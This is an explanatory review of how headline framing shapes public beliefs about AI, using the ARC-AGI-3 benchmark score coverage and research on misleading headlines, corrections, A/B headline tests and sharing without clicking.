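# How headline framing shapes public belief about AI capabilities and risk

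## What a headline frame is, and what an accurate belief about AI would be

Headline framing is the way a headline makes some aspects of a story stand out and leaves others in the background. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because many people see AI research only as headlines in a feed and never open the articles. They use those headlines to form views about what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, and some of them later vote on AI policy or draft the laws.

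Psychologists, political scientists and publishers have all studied headlines, but they have measured different things. Publishers test two versions of a headline to see which gets more clicks. Psychologists ask readers what they believe after reading a headline. Judging whether the headline moved those beliefs closer to the truth also requires knowing the truth, which is often the hard part with AI.

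### Framing, clickbait, exaggeration and falsehood

Framing means presenting something so that some aspects stand out more than others. Researchers distinguish two kinds. An equivalence frame states the same fact in different words. For example, a surgeon can tell a patient that 90% survive the operation or that 10% die. An emphasis frame selects which true facts to stress, so two accurate headlines can leave different impressions. If an insurer's new chatbot halves waiting times and replaces twelve staff, both "Chatbot halves waiting times at insurer" and "Insurer replaces twelve staff with chatbot" are accurate.

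The distinction affects how harshly we should judge the reader. The surgeon's two sentences give the same information, so a patient who agrees to the operation after one and refuses after the other is responding only to the wording. But the insurer's two headlines give different information, so someone who thinks better of chatbots after reading the first has learned something true and drawn a fair conclusion from it. The problem is what the editor left out. News about AI research probably uses emphasis framing far more than equivalence framing, so it is hard to call any particular reader's response a mistake.

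Clickbait is a headline written to win a click, often by withholding or inflating what the article says. "You won't believe what this chatbot told its maker" withholds what the chatbot said, so a person who scrolls past learns almost nothing, except perhaps a vague sense that chatbots do alarming things. Exaggeration is a claim stronger than the study behind it supports, and the usual example is a causal claim where the researchers found only a correlation. If a study finds that programmers who use AI assistants finish more work, a headline saying that assistants speed programmers up is an exaggeration, because faster programmers may simply have been the first to adopt them. Content analysts have counted how often press releases exaggerate in this way.

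All of these differ from falsehood. A fact-checker who knows the facts can identify a false statement. To catch an exaggeration, the checker has to read the study, and the claim may still be true even if the study didn't show it (assistants may well speed programmers up, for example). A clickbait headline may make no checkable claim, and an emphasis frame can contain only true statements. A newsroom could therefore remove every false sentence from its AI coverage and still leave readers with a lopsided view.

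### One test result, two true headlines

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player, human or machine, has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on it. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that it did so with a "provider adapter", software that let it carry its reasoning over from one move to the next. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, which the test's organisers at the ARC Prize Foundation use to compare companies' models like for like.

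An editor could write either of these:

- *GPT-6.2 Astra is first AI to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test*
- *GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70% on ARC-AGI-3 under standard conditions*

A reader of the first will probably conclude that the test is finished and that Astra handles unfamiliar problems at least as well as a person does. Someone who recognises the letters AGI in the test's name may also conclude that Astra is an artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can match people at most tasks. ARC Prize, which organises the test, has warned against that conclusion. Its analysis of an earlier Astra model, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, repeats that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI.

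The second headline suggests that Astra fails about three games in ten and that people, who can solve all of them, remain ahead. That inference is also unreliable because 70.3% is not a pass rate. The score reflects how few actions a player needs as well as whether the player finishes. Which model wins also depends on the setup. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beats Astra on the standard setup. ARC Prize's public results table lists 100.00% for GPT-6.2 and 97.72% for Fable 5.2, but names no setup beside either figure.

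Neither of the two scores is the only honest one, because they measure different things. OpenAI had already made the case for the adapted setup in July, when an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, and in which Sol cleared all six once it could keep its reasoning and condense its longer history. The official setup threw Sol's reasoning away after each action, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains. ARC Prize answered that a standardised setup without company-specific settings keeps the comparison fair. Customers who build on OpenAI's tools can switch those settings on and get something like the higher score, but those who want to know which model copes best with the same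 bare interface need the lower one. ARC Prize now treats these as two separate questions and has said it will report both results.

Reading the full article does not always correct the impression its headline gives. The Brazilian site TecStudio ran the headline *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), which translates as "GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but users point to flaws". The article covers prices and users' complaints at some length but mentions neither the adapter nor the 70.3% figure.

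### From the paper to the reader

A finding goes through several stages before it reaches the public, and different people choose the words at each one. The launch of the earlier GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a well-documented example, because the same split had already appeared: 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter.

In this case, an analysis by the organisers, ARC Prize, took the place of a researchers' paper. ARC Prize put both scores in the first line of the summary and added that it was not claiming the model was AGI.

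Next, a university's press office or a company's communications staff writes the press release, usually with the researchers' agreement. The opening of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave one figure, saying that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the draft that OpenAI had sent to journalists under embargo gave the score as 98.6%, so a reporter who wrote before the launch had yet another figure.

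At many outlets an editor writes the headline, and the reporter may see it only after publication. Sometimes a source in effect writes it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, closed a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", which became the first half of the headline on VentureBeat's launch story. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, called this "an unusually consequential framing" in the body of the piece, where fewer people would see it. Newsrooms also already use language models for headline writing, which is why *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) chose it as its test task.

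Other editors had the same facts on the same day and chose differently. Buntz (2026), *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, also gives the almost perfect result with the adapter in the second half of its headline, which rather weakens the excuse that headlines are too short for a caveat. TNW's launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol without telling readers that the two scores came from different setups. The outlet later acknowledged this and gave the like-for-like scores, 62.7% and 7.8%. But its corrective headline, that the number "came from a harness, not the model" (a harness is the software around a model), is also a frame. Someone who read only that headline could easily think the model had achieved little, although the article later calls the like-for-like gain "an enormous jump".

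Then the outlet's social media staff, the researchers or a stranger posts the story, and each can write a new line above the link. ARC Prize's own post, which Marcus (2026) reproduces in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, kept both scores and drew 293,000 views within hours. Posts by onlookers tend to be shorter. After the November result, one wrote "arc-agi-3 is dead" without giving a score, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Commenters add their own wording in the thread below a post, while moderators and the platform's ranking system affect which comments people see. Finally, the reader tells a colleague about the story the next day, from memory and in their own words.

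The caveat could drop out at any of these points, and it could also reappear, as it did in Buntz's headline and ARC Prize's post. An experiment that varies only the headline holds the rest of this chain constant, which helps isolate the headline's effect but doesn't measure the effects of the other links.

### Beliefs, worry and policy preference

"Public attitudes to AI" can refer to at least four things. A capability belief is a belief about what AI systems can do now or will be able to do by a given date. A risk belief is about how likely or how severe some harm is. Worry is a feeling, and a person can worry about a harm they rate as unlikely. A policy preference is a view about what governments or companies should do, and it depends on a person's politics as well as their beliefs about the technology.

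These can change separately, or in opposite directions for different readers. Morris (2026), in *VET*, sorts talk about AI by valence (is it good or bad?), effectiveness (how well does it work?) and trajectory (how fast is it changing?). In this scheme, what Morris calls AI Hype and AI Doom are both views of AI systems as powerful and improving fast, and they differ only on whether that is good. So the headline about the 100% score might raise two readers' beliefs about AI capabilities by the same amount but delight one and frighten the other. In a survey that asked only "how do you feel about AI?", their responses would cancel out and the headline would appear to have no effect.

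Beliefs about AI risk include how likely a catastrophe is and how soon it could happen. In 2023 several hundred scientists and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Extinction is the clearest example of an existential risk, a term that also covers equally permanent catastrophes. Morris argues that some signers may have meant only that the risk was above zero, possibly over a very long period, while headlines implied that credible authorities thought the end might be near. A reader could form a belief about likelihood or timing from such a headline, so a questionnaire needs separate questions on each.

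Studies differ in which of these they measure, and it is easy to mistake one outcome for another. *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants read positive or negative news articles about robots that work alongside people in factories. The framing strongly affected how participants rated the articles, which confirms that they noticed the tone. Their views of the robots are a separate outcome, and the researchers rightly tested perceived risks, perceived benefits and overall value individually. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review, cites work from 2021 in which people who saw AI presented as technological progress were more supportive of related policies, and people who saw it presented as a risk were less supportive. That work measured support for policies, which can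 fall without anyone changing their estimate of the danger.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Researchers need a measure of accuracy to say whether a headline made a belief better or worse. One such measure is calibration, the match between how likely people think events are and how often those events happen. Of the events a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely, about 70% happen.

A common way to score such beliefs is the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome:

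Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A person who is certain and right scores 0, one who is certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain kind of AI incident will occur within a year, then sees an alarming headline and moves to 50%. The old forecast scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the incident happens and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not. If such incidents happen 30% of the time, the old forecast's expected score is 0.3 × 0.64 + 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.22. The new forecast's is 0.25, so the headline has made the reader slightly less accurate. If such incidents happen 60% of the time, the old forecast's expected score is 0.6 × 0.64 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.40 and the new one's is still 0.25, so the same headline has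 made the reader much more accurate.

If the true frequency is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected score equals *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². The first term is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove, and the second is the penalty for being off. Moving the forecast from 20% to 50% therefore improves the expected score whenever the true frequency is above 35%, the midpoint. An experiment that finds alarming headlines raise beliefs about AI risk does not by itself show that the headlines mislead, because the new beliefs could be more or less accurate than the old ones.

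This kind of scoring requires known outcomes, which are not always available for AI. Human extinction has no past frequency to measure, so researchers can compare the public's estimates of existential risk only with those of experts, who disagree widely. Morris notes that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has at different times put the chance of doom at 10%, 20% and even 50%, and that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky puts it near 100%. Beliefs about capabilities are easier to check if the question is specific enough. The answer to "Can GPT-6.2 Astra score above 90% on ARC-AGI-3?" is yes with the adapter and no on the standard setup, so researchers who don't specify the setup in a survey will mark some well-informed people wrong.

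### What each kind of evidence can show

When researchers randomly assign texts in a survey experiment, they can trace differences in respondents' answers to the texts. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reports a study in which people answered questions about AI before and after reading passages that varied in how much they attributed human capacities to the systems; any immediate effects were modest. Without random assignment, a link between what people read and what they believe may exist because people who already fear AI look for frightening news.

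| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiments on headlines | Whether wording alone changes what readers understand, remember or infer | Whether the same happens outside the laboratory, or with AI news |
| Publishers' headline tests | Which wording earns the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by times shown) among real readers | What anyone came to believe, including those who did not click |
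| Content analyses | How often press releases and news stories go beyond the research | Whether readers took the exaggeration in |
| Single cases | Where along the path one finding changed, and who changed it | How common such changes are |
| Survey experiments about AI | Whether a text moves capability beliefs, risk beliefs, worry or policy preferences soon after reading | How long the effect lasts, and whether it brings people nearer the truth |
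| Opinion surveys | What people believe at a given date and, on checkable questions, how far off they are | Whether headlines had anything to do with it |
| Studies of officials | Whether people with power respond to framing as the public does | Whether the response carries through into decisions |
| Tests of remedies | Whether better wording, reader training, corrections or moderation improve accuracy | Whether publishers and platforms would adopt them |

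## Laboratory experiments on how headlines change what readers understand

Researchers who study headlines in the laboratory usually take one article, write two or more headlines for it, show each reader one version at random, and then test what the reader remembers and concludes. The main experiments of this kind used stories about burglary, genetically modified (GM) food, wine and the American jobs figures, so they bear on AI news only by analogy. But they do test whether reading the article corrects the impression left by a misleading headline, which matters for AI news too.

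### Misleading headlines on accurate articles

Much of the later work builds on two experiments in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2014). The experiments tested headlines that stressed a minor point in the article instead of its main one. Such headlines are emphasis frames, like the 100% and 70% headlines about GPT-6.2 Astra.

Students at the University of Western Australia each read four short articles, two factual and two opinion pieces. *How Headlines Change the Way We Think* (Konnikova, 2014) describes one of the factual articles, which reported that burglaries had risen by 0.2% over the past year but fallen by 10% over the decade. The article made clear that the long decline was the important trend. Some students saw the headline "Downward trend in burglary rate" and others saw "Number of burglaries going up". After reading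 all four articles, the students took an unexpected quiz, in which some questions tested their memory and others required them to draw conclusions.

The misleading headlines hurt students' memory. Those who had seen them scored 46% on average, compared with 58% for the others, according to Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*. But the headlines did not change the students' conclusions, as both groups predicted that the crime rate would fall the following year.

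The opinion pieces produced the opposite pattern. One of them contrasted the views of a member of the public who worried about GM food with those of a scientist. Its headline was either "GM foods may pose long-term health risks" or "GM foods are safe". The headline did not affect what students remembered, but those who saw the alarming one predicted far higher public-health costs from GM food than the evidence in the article warranted.

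Konnikova concludes that subtly misleading headlines do more damage than blatantly misleading ones, because readers notice the blatant ones and correct for them. That may be right, but the experiment can't show it, because the two kinds of article also differed in topic and structure. Readers of the burglary story could tell from the figures which way the trend ran, whereas readers of the GM food story had to decide whom to believe, and the headline may have influenced that decision. Much reporting on AI risk resembles the GM food story, with one worried researcher, one sceptical one and no agreed figure, so the result for opinion pieces is probably more relevant to it.

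In the second experiment, 47 students read invented crime stories, each with a photograph of one of the people involved. The headline referred either to that person or to someone else, so "Man charged over Thornlie murder" might appear with a picture of the victim. The students then rated the faces on qualities such as trustworthiness and aggression. They judged victims more harshly when the headline was about the criminal, and criminals more kindly when it was about the victim, even though the caption and text identified the person pictured.

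These samples are small. The first experiment had 51 students, so the true gap in memory could be much smaller or larger than 12 percentage points.

### Larger samples and real science news

*Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* (Carcioppolo, Lun and McFarlane, 2022) reports a similar test on far more people, using stories from real news outlets. The first study used a *Cosmopolitan* article headlined "White wine has a scary link to skin cancer", although the research behind it had found only a modest increase in risk. The researchers kept that exaggerated headline, wrote an accurate one and one phrased as a question, and showed each of 629 American adults one of the three, either alone or with the article.

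Participants then answered three questions about what the article said (recognition) and three that required applying it to a new case (comprehension). Among people shown the accurate headline, those who also got the article answered an average of 0.73 more recognition questions correctly than those who got only the headline. The article made almost no difference to recognition scores when the headline was exaggerated.

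That alarming result did not recur in the second study, which had 1,674 participants and used three stories, about air pollution, taste and personality, and HIV research in mice. The researchers preregistered it, meaning they recorded their plan before collecting data. The differences they report imply that, among people who saw only a headline, those shown the exaggerated version answered about 0.55 fewer recognition questions correctly on average than those shown the accurate one. Giving people the article as well reduced this gap by about two-thirds, to 0.19.

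Even the remaining gap may overstate how much harm the exaggerated headlines did. One accurate headline was "London air pollution cancels positive health effects of exercise in those over 60", and one test item asked whether pollution wipes out the benefits of exercise for most people. The headline nearly gave readers the answer, which probably accounts for some of its advantage.

Neither study found that headlines changed how vulnerable people felt to the harm in the story. This is weak evidence that alarming AI headlines leave risk beliefs unchanged, because the researchers asked participants about danger from their own habits, such as drinking a lot of white wine. A teetotaller would answer no whatever the headline. The researchers did not ask how dangerous white wine is for people in general, which would have been closer to a risk belief about AI.

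### Why reading the article may not be enough

Ecker and colleagues explain their results in two parts. A headline pushes readers towards one interpretation of what follows, and readers then struggle to update their memory when the article points elsewhere. In the burglary story, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The reader sees "Number of burglaries going up" and expects a story about rising crime, which brings related knowledge to mind.
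2. While reading, they pay more attention to the 0.2% rise, because it fits, and treat the ten-year fall as background.
3. They reach the sentence explaining that the fall is what matters. A careful reader revises their view, but the first interpretation stays in memory alongside the new one.
4. When a question comes up later, details that fit the headline come to mind more easily than details that don't.

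The experiments measured only the end of this sequence, so the middle steps are still a plausible guess. Carcioppolo and colleagues tried to observe how people processed the stories by asking them to list all their thoughts about what they had read. The number of thoughts did not explain any of the headlines' effect. The researchers suggest that future studies record whether readers were agreeing with the article or arguing against it, which a simple count does not show.

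### The continued influence effect

The idea that readers struggle to update their memory comes from research on corrections. In the continued influence effect, information that people first believed tends to keep affecting their reasoning after a clear correction. This can happen even when they remember and believe the correction.

In the standard experiment, people read 10 to 15 short messages about an unfolding event, such as a warehouse fire. An early message gives a likely cause, for example cans of paint and gas cylinders in the storeroom, and a later one withdraws it. The researchers then ask questions such as how the fire could have been avoided, and count the answers that still rely on the withdrawn cause. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018) report in *Some misinformation is more easily countered* that a correction typically only halves the number of such answers.

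Psychologists have two main explanations for why people keep relying on false information after it has been corrected. One is that the false information and the correction both stay in memory, and people sometimes fail to suppress the false part. The other is that people build a mental model of the event, and when a correction removes the cause, they would rather keep the false cause than leave the event unexplained. This second explanation fits the finding that corrections work better when they supply a replacement cause, such as arson in a story about a fire.

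Rich and Zaragoza (2016), in *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports*, asked whether a false hint is harder to correct than a false statement. In their first experiment, as described in Pacific Standard's *The Unique Danger of Implied Misinformation*, 357 students read 13 bulletins about a jewellery theft from a couple's home. One version said the couple's son might have taken the jewellery box. Another mentioned only that he was paying off gambling debts, and a third did not implicate him. About half the readers of each version then learned that he had been away on business and could not have done it. After 20 minutes of unrelated tasks, everyone answered nine factual questions and nine that required inference.

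The correction made both groups rely less on the idea that the son was guilty, but the effect was much smaller among those who had read only the hint. A second experiment, in which the correction also pointed to someone else, had the same result. A third ruled out the possibility that readers of the hint didn't believe the correction. Rich and Zaragoza suspect that these readers had inferred the son's guilt themselves, building a richer story that was harder to give up.

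Headlines often imply things they don't state, partly because they are so short. For example, many readers of the invented headline "AI lab pulls model days after engineers raise alarm" would infer that the model was dangerous. If the engineers had only found a billing fault, the editor would still have no false statement to retract.

The evidence that hints are harder to correct than direct statements is much weaker than the evidence that misinformation in general continues to influence people after a correction. Connor Desai and Reimers tested the difference with 115 people and two stories. In a story about a warehouse fire, the hint was harder to correct than the statement. In a story about a van crash, the correction worked well for both, and hardly anyone went on blaming the driver's drinking. The researchers note that the crash correction included evidence, a test showing no alcohol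 in the driver's system, while the fire correction only withdrew the earlier claim. They also urge caution, since one of their groups had only 11 people and the difference between hint and statement disappeared when they included participants who had failed attention checks.

Some readers may also reconcile the hint with the correction and believe both. For example, they could conclude that the son was away on business but had given his keys to a thief. Reynolds (2020) calls this misintegration in *Why Does Misinformation Persist?*. In Reynolds's earlier work, hints were harder to correct only among people who did not reconcile the two accounts. In the 2020 dissertation, Reynolds tested whether hints persist because they make the false explanation easier to retrieve from memory, and found that this did not explain the difference.

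The basic effect has held up much better. The first experiment in *You don't have to tell a story!*, a registered report (a study whose plan a journal reviews before the researchers have results), found a small but reliable effect among roughly 800 people. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, a 2026 eye-tracking study, reproduced the effect with new stories about fictional news events.

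A misleading headline is a slightly different case. In these experiments a later message openly withdraws the earlier one, whereas readers of the burglary article had to notice for themselves that its headline had misled them.

### Experiments in which the headline made little difference

Munger, Luca and colleagues (2020) tested a more emotional kind of clickbait in *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust, and Learning* and found no effect. They compared plain political headlines with versions that told readers how the other party would feel. In their 2019 manuscript, "Trump economic policies working" became "Democrats won't like this economic news: Trump policies working!", and a matching pair said the policies were not working. All four headlines led to the same neutral article about the monthly jobs figures. A comparison group read a sports story.

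The researchers expected the clickbait versions to make people remember more, trust online media less and feel more hostile towards the other party. They found none of these effects among 1,608 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, or among 1,303 people who had clicked on a Facebook advertisement. Participants who read the article generally answered more of the factual questions correctly than those who read about sports, so they had not simply ignored it.

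Both samples have problems, though. When the survey asked people to open the story in a new tab, 31% of the Facebook group dropped out, compared with 6% of the Mechanical Turk group. According to the summary of a talk by Munger at Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, the Mechanical Turk sample was "essentially useless" because it included nobody with low digital literacy, the group the researchers expected clickbait to affect most.

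These null results are also consistent with Ecker's. Munger and colleagues made a headline more exciting without changing its factual claim, whereas Ecker and colleagues changed which fact looked like the point of the story. The choice of facts may matter more than the emotional wording. An experiment that varied the two separately would help settle this.

Smoak, Barideaux and Christ (2026), in *Framing the News*, also varied emotional tone. In their first study, 116 students read an AI-written article about censorship under a positive, negative or neutral headline. The headline did not affect how interesting, informative or biased they found the article, or how likely they were to share it. But the students had barely noticed the tone. They rated the positive headline 5.5 on average and the negative one 4.7 on a scale from 1 (negative) to 9 (positive), although the negative one included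 the words "slaughter" and "hurt".

The researchers' main analysis included only the 47 students who had rated the headline's tone as intended. The averages are exact eighths and sevenths, which suggests that only eight of these students had seen the positive headline and seven the negative one. Neither this analysis nor one of the full sample found an effect, but the experiment is a poor test of whether tone matters because students hardly noticed the tone.

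For the second study, the researchers wrote punchier headlines and had 143 students type them out before reading. They paired each headline with an article whose tone either matched or clashed, expecting a match to help comprehension. Instead, the only difference they found was that students who saw the positive headline understood the negative article better than the positive one. This effect did not appear in a further sample of 191 students recruited through the survey platform Prolific, and it was probably a fluke.

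Other studies suggest that a headline's effect depends on the story beneath it. *Here's What to Know About Clickbait* (2020) reports that whether clickbait or traditional headlines were associated with better memory depended on whether the text had been edited. The Engaging News Project, a research group that tests news formats, notes that headlines such as "gene causes high blood pressure" had little effect on attitudes towards genetic determinism, the view that genes fix people's traits. This is one of the few results about science news, and a reason not to assume that a headline about an AI study will change general views of AI.

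### Students, single stories and immediate tests

Experiments that make everyone read the article probably understate the effect of headlines on the public. Smoak and colleagues, for example, did not let participants continue until they had spent two or three minutes on the page. Outside the laboratory, many people never open the article, and some share it without seeing the paragraph that corrects the headline. In Carcioppolo and colleagues' second study, the gap in recognition was almost three times as large among people who saw only the headline.

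Most of the experiments also tested readers within minutes, and it is unclear which way this biases the results. In *You don’t have to tell a story!*, average memory scores fell from 81% in an immediate test to 62% after a delay, and corrections became less effective. A headline's influence could fade at the same rate, or it could grow if people forget an article's details faster than its headline.

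The small number of stories may be a bigger weakness than the small number of students. An experiment with 357 students can measure quite precisely how students respond to a story about one jewellery theft, but the results can change a lot with a different story, as they did with the fire and the van crash. Readers also have no earlier opinions to defend about invented events, whereas they usually have some about AI. These limitations are common across the field. *What do we study when we study misinformation?* (2023), a review of 555 experimental papers, found too many American and European samples and too much attention to the short-term effects of brief texts.

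Of the findings about headlines themselves, the effect on memory has the best support. Ecker and colleagues found it in a small sample, and Carcioppolo and colleagues found something similar in two larger ones. The evidence on whether readers still draw sound conclusions is mixed. Among people who read the whole article, clickbait headlines left comprehension unchanged in the wine study and slightly reduced it in the later study. Carcioppolo and colleagues, Munger and colleagues, and Smoak and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with photographs or the one in which a headline changed predictions about the cost of GM food. The GM food result is the closest of these results to a headline changing a belief about AI risk, but it comes from a single experiment with 51 students.

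## What publishers' tests and platform data show about clicks and shares

Laboratory experiments on headlines usually have a few hundred participants, who know that researchers are studying them. Publishers test headlines on millions of unaware readers. These larger samples let publishers detect much smaller effects of wording, but the tests record only whether people click.

### How a headline test works

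Publishers use A/B tests to compare headlines for the same story. In *Optimizing Content with A/B Headline Testing*, Hagar and Diakopoulos (2019) describe the usual procedure, based on interviews with ten people who work with headlines at American media companies or supply the testing software. A reporter or editor writes several headlines, often two to five, and loads them into the software, which shows each homepage visitor one version. The software counts clicks until one version is ahead by more than chance would explain. Some systems then show everyone the winner automatically, while others leave the decision to an editor.

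The competing headlines can make quite different claims. In one *New York Post* test, the options included "Is watching porn harmful to your health?" and "This is what porn does to your brain". The first leaves open whether porn is harmful, while the second implies a known effect.

The largest public collection of such tests comes from Upworthy, an American site that launched in 2012 and became famous for clickbait. *The Upworthy Research Archive, a time series of 32,487 experiments* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) documents the site's tests from January 2013 to April 2015. Each test compared several "packages", usually a headline with a picture, for the same article.

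Most of these tests were small. The median test had four packages, 14,342 impressions (times the site served a package) and 201 clicks, according to *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (2024). That is about 50 clicks per package, and chance alone would often shift that number by about seven. A word that raised clicks by 2% would add one click, which an editor could not have distinguished from chance. Researchers can detect effects of that size only by pooling thousands of tests.

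### Negative words at Upworthy

*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 22,743 headline tests, which covered about 105,000 headline versions and drew 5.7 million clicks from more than 370 million impressions. The researchers used a standard word list to count the positive and negative words in each headline. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

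The 2.3% is a relative increase, not a rise of 2.3 percentage points. Across all the tests, about 1.54% of impressions led to a click, or 15,400 per million, so a 2.3% increase adds about 354 clicks per million impressions. The researchers estimated the effect using only the 12,448 tests in which the headline varied. The average click-through rate in those tests was 1.39%, which would make the gain about 320 clicks per million. At either rate, a negative word added roughly one click per 3,000 impressions.

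An article's position on the page can affect clicks much more than a gloomy word in its headline. In the experiment in *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (2026), moving a political article from the bottom of a list to the top raised its predicted chance of a click by 141% to 162%. So an editor who wants more people to read a story about AI would probably gain more by moving it up the page.

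The type of negative word also mattered. Words linked to sadness raised clicks at Upworthy, while words linked to fear lowered them, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Anger had no clear effect. Headlines about the dangers of AI often appeal to fear, so the 2.3% increase may not apply to them.

Longer headlines also got more clicks, and on a common scale the effect of length was more than twice that of negative words. This is mildly encouraging for editors who want to fit in a caveat, such as a mention of the adapter behind GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score, although Upworthy's writers probably used the extra words to tease readers.

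The causal claim has a weakness. Upworthy randomised which headline each visitor saw, but its writers chose the words, and two headlines for the same story usually differed in many ways. In one test about a child's response to some cartoons, "I Knew Which One She's Pick, But It Still Crushed Me" had a click-through rate of 1.10%, while a version that called the child's words "Incredibly Troubling" had 0.66%. Both headlines are gloomy, but they differ in what they reveal and whose feelings they describe. Robertson and colleagues adjusted for length and complexity, but they couldn't adjust for everything that tends to accompany a negative word.

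### The 2024 correction

In 2024 the archive's creators announced that 22% of the tests might not have been properly random, after another researcher noticed that some packages in the same test had received suspiciously unequal numbers of viewers. According to Matias, the most likely cause was a fault in the cache, which stores copies of web pages to cope with surges in traffic. From 25 June 2013 to 10 January 2014, the cache seems to have stored a page with one package and shown it to every visitor until the copy expired, then done the same with another. People who visited at different times therefore saw different headlines, so a difference in clicks could reflect who was online at the time.

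The Upworthy Research Archive's creators contacted seven research teams that had published causal findings from the archive, and the teams repeated their analyses without the suspect tests. None of the findings changed materially, and Robertson and colleagues' results were nearly identical. The creators now discourage researchers from using tests from the affected months to confirm hypotheses.

*Linguistic effects on news headline success*, by a different team, had also found that negative emotion words raised clicks, after comparing 24,333 pairs of headlines. But its data came from the same archive, so the agreement shows that the result holds under a different method of analysis, not that readers of other sites behave the same way.

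### Headlines about "us" and "them"

Upworthy headlines with identity language (words that draw attention to social groups) also got more clicks, whether or not they were negative. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) analysed 43,932 Upworthy headlines. Those with only negative language got 4.3% more clicks, those with only identity language got 5.9% more, and those with both got 9.9% more, which is close to the sum of the two separate effects.

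Negative language about an out-group (a group other than the reader's own) raised engagement by 14.1%, compared with 1.6% for negative language about the reader's own group. AI stories have many possible out-groups, such as tech billionaires or a rival country's laboratories. An editor who wants clicks may therefore have more reason to write about who is building a dangerous system than about the danger itself, though this is an extrapolation from stories on other subjects.

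### No average effect across 398 sites

*Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online*, a preprint that draws on more than 150,000 headline tests from 398 news platforms worldwide, casts doubt on how widely the Upworthy result applies. On average, negative wording had no effect on engagement. But its effect varied greatly across platforms, and neither story content nor platform structure explained the variation.

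The researchers looked for an explanation in five experiments with a total of 8,369 people. In some, participants imagined browsing for either credible news or something fun, then rated how likely they were to read various articles. One headline was "Congress Passes Budget in Close Vote After Intense Discussions". A harsher headline for the same story began "Congress Reeks of Chaos and Contempt". Participants who wanted credible news tended to see negative headlines as attempts to manipulate them, which made them less willing to read the articles, even on topics important to society. The same language could make a story more appealing to those who wanted enjoyment.

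This could reconcile the two sets of results. Most of Upworthy's visitors hadn't come for sober reporting, so it may have been one of the sites where negative headlines attract more clicks. The finding of no average effect also doesn't rule out a true average across all sites as small as Upworthy's 2.3%, which would be hard to detect among such large differences between sites. The results may also differ because Upworthy's tests are more than a decade old, and its headlines were already attracting fewer clicks towards the end of the period.

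In *Negativity Biases Online*, Noh and Soroka (2025) followed the choices of roughly 25,000 SmartNews app users over six months and found lasting differences between individuals. A site's average therefore depends partly on which people it attracts.

The explanation based on readers' goals is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The experiments measured what people said they would read after imagining a goal, while the headline tests measured real clicks by people whose goals were unknown. If the explanation is right, an alarming headline about AI could gain clicks on an entertainment site and lose them on a site people visit for reliable technical news.

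No published headline test seems to have looked at AI stories separately. Robertson and colleagues sorted Upworthy's stories into topics such as entertainment, parenting, and government and the economy, but had no category for technology. The Journalist's Resource describes an analysis of nearly 20,000 headlines that *The Washington Post* tested between March 2021 and December 2022, ending less than three weeks after ChatGPT's release. Chartbeat's *What AI Headline Testing reveals about audience engagement* compares headlines that newsrooms wrote with and without the help of AI, regardless of the story's topic.

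### Sharing without clicking

People also share headlines, often without opening the article. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (Sundar et al., 2024) analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020. About 75% of the shares came from people who had not clicked the link. The proportion was higher for politically extreme content and for content that matched the user's own politics.

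The researchers who found that 75% of Facebook shares were made without a click counted shares rather than users, and a few very active people can account for a large part of them. Suppose ten people each open one article and then share it, while an eleventh person shares 30 links without opening any. Then 30 of the 40 shares, or 75%, happened without a click, although ten of the 11 people opened what they shared. *Study finds 75% of Facebook shares are made without reading the content* (Dolan, 2024) comes close to treating the figure as a proportion of users when its opening sentence says "most social media users" share links without clicking first.

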